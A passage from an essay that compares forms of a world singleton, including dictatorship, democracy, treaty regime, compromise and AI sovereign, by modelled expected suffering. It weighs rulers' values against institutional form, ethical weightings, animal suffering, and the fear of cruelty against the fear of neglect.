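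These figures still assume that new dictators sometimes end the abuses of old ones. If the ruler never died or changed course, the correction rate would fall to zero and the score would eventually approach 300.

Evidence about ordinary democracies leaves a wide range for this yearly chance. At Good Authority, the political scientist Daniel Treisman used income, growth, political history and neighbouring countries to estimate the risk that democracy in the United States would break down. He put it at almost one in 25 a year at its 19th-century peak and less than one in 3,000 by 2016. The average democracy's recent breakdown rate, calculated earlier as roughly 1.5% a year, is much higher than that 2016 estimate.

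According to V-Dem's *U-turns*, countries restored democracy after 54% of the breakdowns of the last 30 years. If the other 46% are permanent, Treisman's lowest estimate gives a score of about 23 over a thousand years, and the average rate gives about 88.

An annual risk of one in 3,000 is probably too optimistic even for the United States. Treisman found that no democracy had ever failed with an income above $22,000 per person, or after surviving for 65 years. But it would take about 9,000 country-years without a failure to be reasonably sure that the risk was below one in 3,000, and rich democracies haven't accumulated nearly that many. Nord and colleagues no longer classify the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. They still classify it as a democracy, so this doesn't refute Treisman's estimate, but such rapid change is hard to reconcile with a risk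 that small.

### Do values matter more than form?

A more basic objection is that the form of a singleton is the wrong thing to compare. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the final values of powerful people, meaning what they want for its own sake, may matter more in the long term than the political system they live under. On this view, a reviewer should spend less time on constitutions and more on the rulers' final values.

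The essay argues in part that values create political systems. People who believe that much of humanity is irredeemably evil can't accept giving those people votes and equal rights, so they need a totalitarian state to get what they want. The essay attributes 69% of the deaths in its count of mass violence to fanatics, and almost 80% of those deaths happened under totalitarian regimes.

In the past, one person or a small group could do little harm without controlling a state. With a superintelligent AI that obeyed them, such people might cause astronomical harm even in a world without tyrannical governments. More generally, the essay predicts that deliberate harm will become the main danger as technology improves, because people will gain control over disease, famine and accidents, and what happens will depend increasingly on what they intend.

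The figures for mass violence can't separate the effects of values and form very well, because fanatics were responsible for about 90% of the deaths under totalitarian regimes. The essay's comparison of North and South Korea is more helpful. South Korea also had authoritarian governments for most of its first four decades, yet its people never suffered as North Koreans have. That supports the view that rulers' aims matter a great deal. But South Koreans eventually won free elections, while the same family still rules the North, so the systems also differed in how easily people could change them.

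The argument from technology is weaker for a singleton than for a world with many powers. A singleton can by definition control the major features of its domain, so a private citizen could build a hell only if the top agency allowed it or failed to notice. The prediction that deliberate harm will dominate is also doubtful. Better technology has reduced accidental harm to humans, but it has also made factory farming possible.

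The main reply is that the form affects whose values win. The essay estimates that 6% to 12% of people could count as ideological fanatics, based mostly on surveys about support for violence. Yet it finds that fanatical ideologies clearly govern only three authoritarian states, with about 2% of the world's population. If one person in ten is a fanatic, a single ruler picked at random has a 10% chance of being one, while a committee of nine picked at random has less than a 0.1% chance of a fanatical majority. Real rulers aren't picked at random, and the essay argues that fanatics are more willing to seize power, but that makes it even more important to have a form in which power is hard to seize.

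The form also affects how long bad values last. Suppose one ruler in ten is cruel and every ruler serves for 30 years. Cruel rulers are then in power 10% of the time. Shortening every term equally wouldn't change this, but if people can remove cruel rulers after five years and keep the others for 20, the share falls to about 2.7%. This works only if the people who can remove a ruler object to the cruelty. Voters who don't care about hens, for example, won't remove a government for being cruel to hens.

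Boerner's *Which Form of Government Is Best?* describes related research by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin. They found, to their surprise, that democracies do best in the long run when crises are possible, because democracies are flexible. They studied how well governments perform, and a government can perform well while ignoring suffering. Still, the ability to replace the people in charge when circumstances change should also help after the discovery of a new group of victims.

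Even if the first dictator is certain to start well, the dictatorship scores worse than the treaty regime over the first century. With the other assumptions unchanged, its score falls from 79 to 48, while the treaty regime's is 30. The dictatorship would match the democracy in the long run only if no more than about one in 57 new dictators started a period of mass suffering.

Forethought agrees with the essay that whether values persist matters much more than whether a particular regime does. But some of the ways it says values could persist depend on institutions, such as a constitution or treaty that AI enforces indefinitely. It also expects people to become able to edit their own minds, so that a religious zealot could choose never to doubt again. Voters could still replace an elected president who did this, but nobody could restore a dictator's ability to doubt.

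Values probably matter more than form for how bad the worst outcomes are, but the form affects how likely values that lead to those outcomes are to gain power and whether anyone can dislodge them. The essay accepts much of this. It calls authoritarianism a key risk factor for totalitarianism, because an autocrat already has most of the machinery totalitarian rule needs, and it recommends protecting democracies. A reviewer who knows what the rulers want should use that knowledge, especially for a dictator or an AI sovereign, whose values face few other limits. But the form is easier to check, because rulers can lie about their values more easily than they can hide who commands the police.

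### How the ranking depends on ethics

The scores count only suffering. Many people would also count happiness, which can change which form is best. Suppose each form has as many happy beings in good periods as victims in bad ones, and one happy being offsets one victim at severity 1. The AI sovereign then has a net value of 792 in the first century, compared with 77 for the democracy, because it creates ten times as many minds and most of them are probably happy. It stays ahead for that century even if it takes eight happy beings to offset one victim, but not if it takes nine. In the long run, when it spends half its time in the bad state, its net value is zero and the democracy's is 67.

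Someone who thinks that happiness can't make up for extreme suffering would ignore this extra value. One reason to do so comes from Knutsson (2025), who argues in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that it is especially hard to justify exposing someone to a risk of extreme suffering, without their consent, for another person's "pure benefit", meaning a benefit that doesn't reduce anything bad. For example, it seems right to drive a little too fast to get an injured person to hospital, even though this slightly increases the danger to pedestrians, but wrong to endanger them in the same way just to make somebody's pleasure more intense.

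Creating happy people who would otherwise not exist may be a pure benefit. On Knutsson's view, the AI sovereign's extra happy minds would therefore do little to justify the risk to its victims, who couldn't consent and might get nothing in return. The justification would be stronger if the AI also relieved existing suffering, such as that of wild animals. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists, but the argument about pure benefits doesn't depend on this doubt.

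People also disagree about how much extra weight the worst suffering deserves. If we squared the severity numbers, the dictator's score for the first century would rise to 238 and the AI sovereign's would stay at 104, so the dictator would rank worst. In the long run, the AI sovereign would still rank worst, with 500 against 300.

Very unlikely disasters can matter more than any of this. Suppose an AI sovereign has a one-in-10,000 chance of having its values permanently reversed, and would then produce a million times as much suffering as a democracy in the bad state. This risk adds 10,000 to the AI sovereign's score. Anyone who takes such estimates literally would reject an AI sovereign whatever the other numbers were. The reversal might be left out by someone who distrusts all estimates of tiny probabilities, but they would then be ignoring what could be the worst outcome.

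How suffering is spread across the world can matter too. A person who most fears a world with no refuge would favour the treaty regime, because its members are unlikely to all fail at once. But anyone who finds even one torture state intolerable would rank that regime last, because 200 separate countries would almost always include one.

The choice of which beings count may change the comparison most. If only humans count, the democracy could have a correction rate of 2% a year, and its long-run share of time in the bad state would fall from 16.7% to 4.8%. If farmed animals count fully, the world is arguably in the bad state already. Every form would then start in that state, and the most urgent matter would be how soon each one ended animal farming.

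With the same failure and correction rates, the dictator does best by that standard, spending 68% of the first century in the bad state. The democracy spends 79%, the treaty regime 80%, the compromise 87% and the AI sovereign 99.5%. With a correction rate of 0.2%, which may be more realistic for animals, the democracy would spend 91% of the century in that state. The dictator comes first only because one person can end a practice quickly. The model assumes a one-in-three chance that a new ruler would want to, which is generous when the victims are hens. An AI sovereign could also come first if its makers had built it to end factory farming.

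Wild animals already suffer on Earth under every form of government. Someone who gives their suffering full moral weight might accept more risk from an AI sovereign if there were good evidence that it cared about these animals, because no other form of singleton seems likely to help them on a large scale.

### Fear of cruelty and fear of neglect

Two people can agree on all the facts and both want to prevent as much suffering as possible, but still choose different forms. Suppose a world democracy would spend 1% of the time in deliberate mass cruelty, because voters protect themselves from cruel rulers fairly well, and 20% in mass neglect, because voters overlook beings who can't vote. Suppose a compromise would spend 4% of the time in cruelty, because factions sometimes carry out threats, and 8% in neglect, because small factions secure protections that require little from the others. The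 number of victims is the same in every case.

If a victim of cruelty counts the same as a victim of neglect, the democracy scores 21 and the compromise 12. If a victim of cruelty counts ten times as much, the democracy scores 30 and the compromise 48. The two scores are equal when a victim of cruelty counts four times as much.

Someone who fears cruelty might also consider an AI sovereign with a fixed prohibition on torture, because it wouldn't need to bargain with people who want eternal punishment. But anyone choosing this form would have to be very sure that the AI's values couldn't be reversed. For someone who fears neglect, an indifferent AI is close to the worst case, and a dictator who happened to care about digital minds could be better than a democracy that didn't.

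A change within a form could satisfy both people. If guardians with real powers reduced neglect under the democracy from 20% to 8% without making cruelty more likely, the democracy would beat the compromise however much extra weight either person gave to cruelty.
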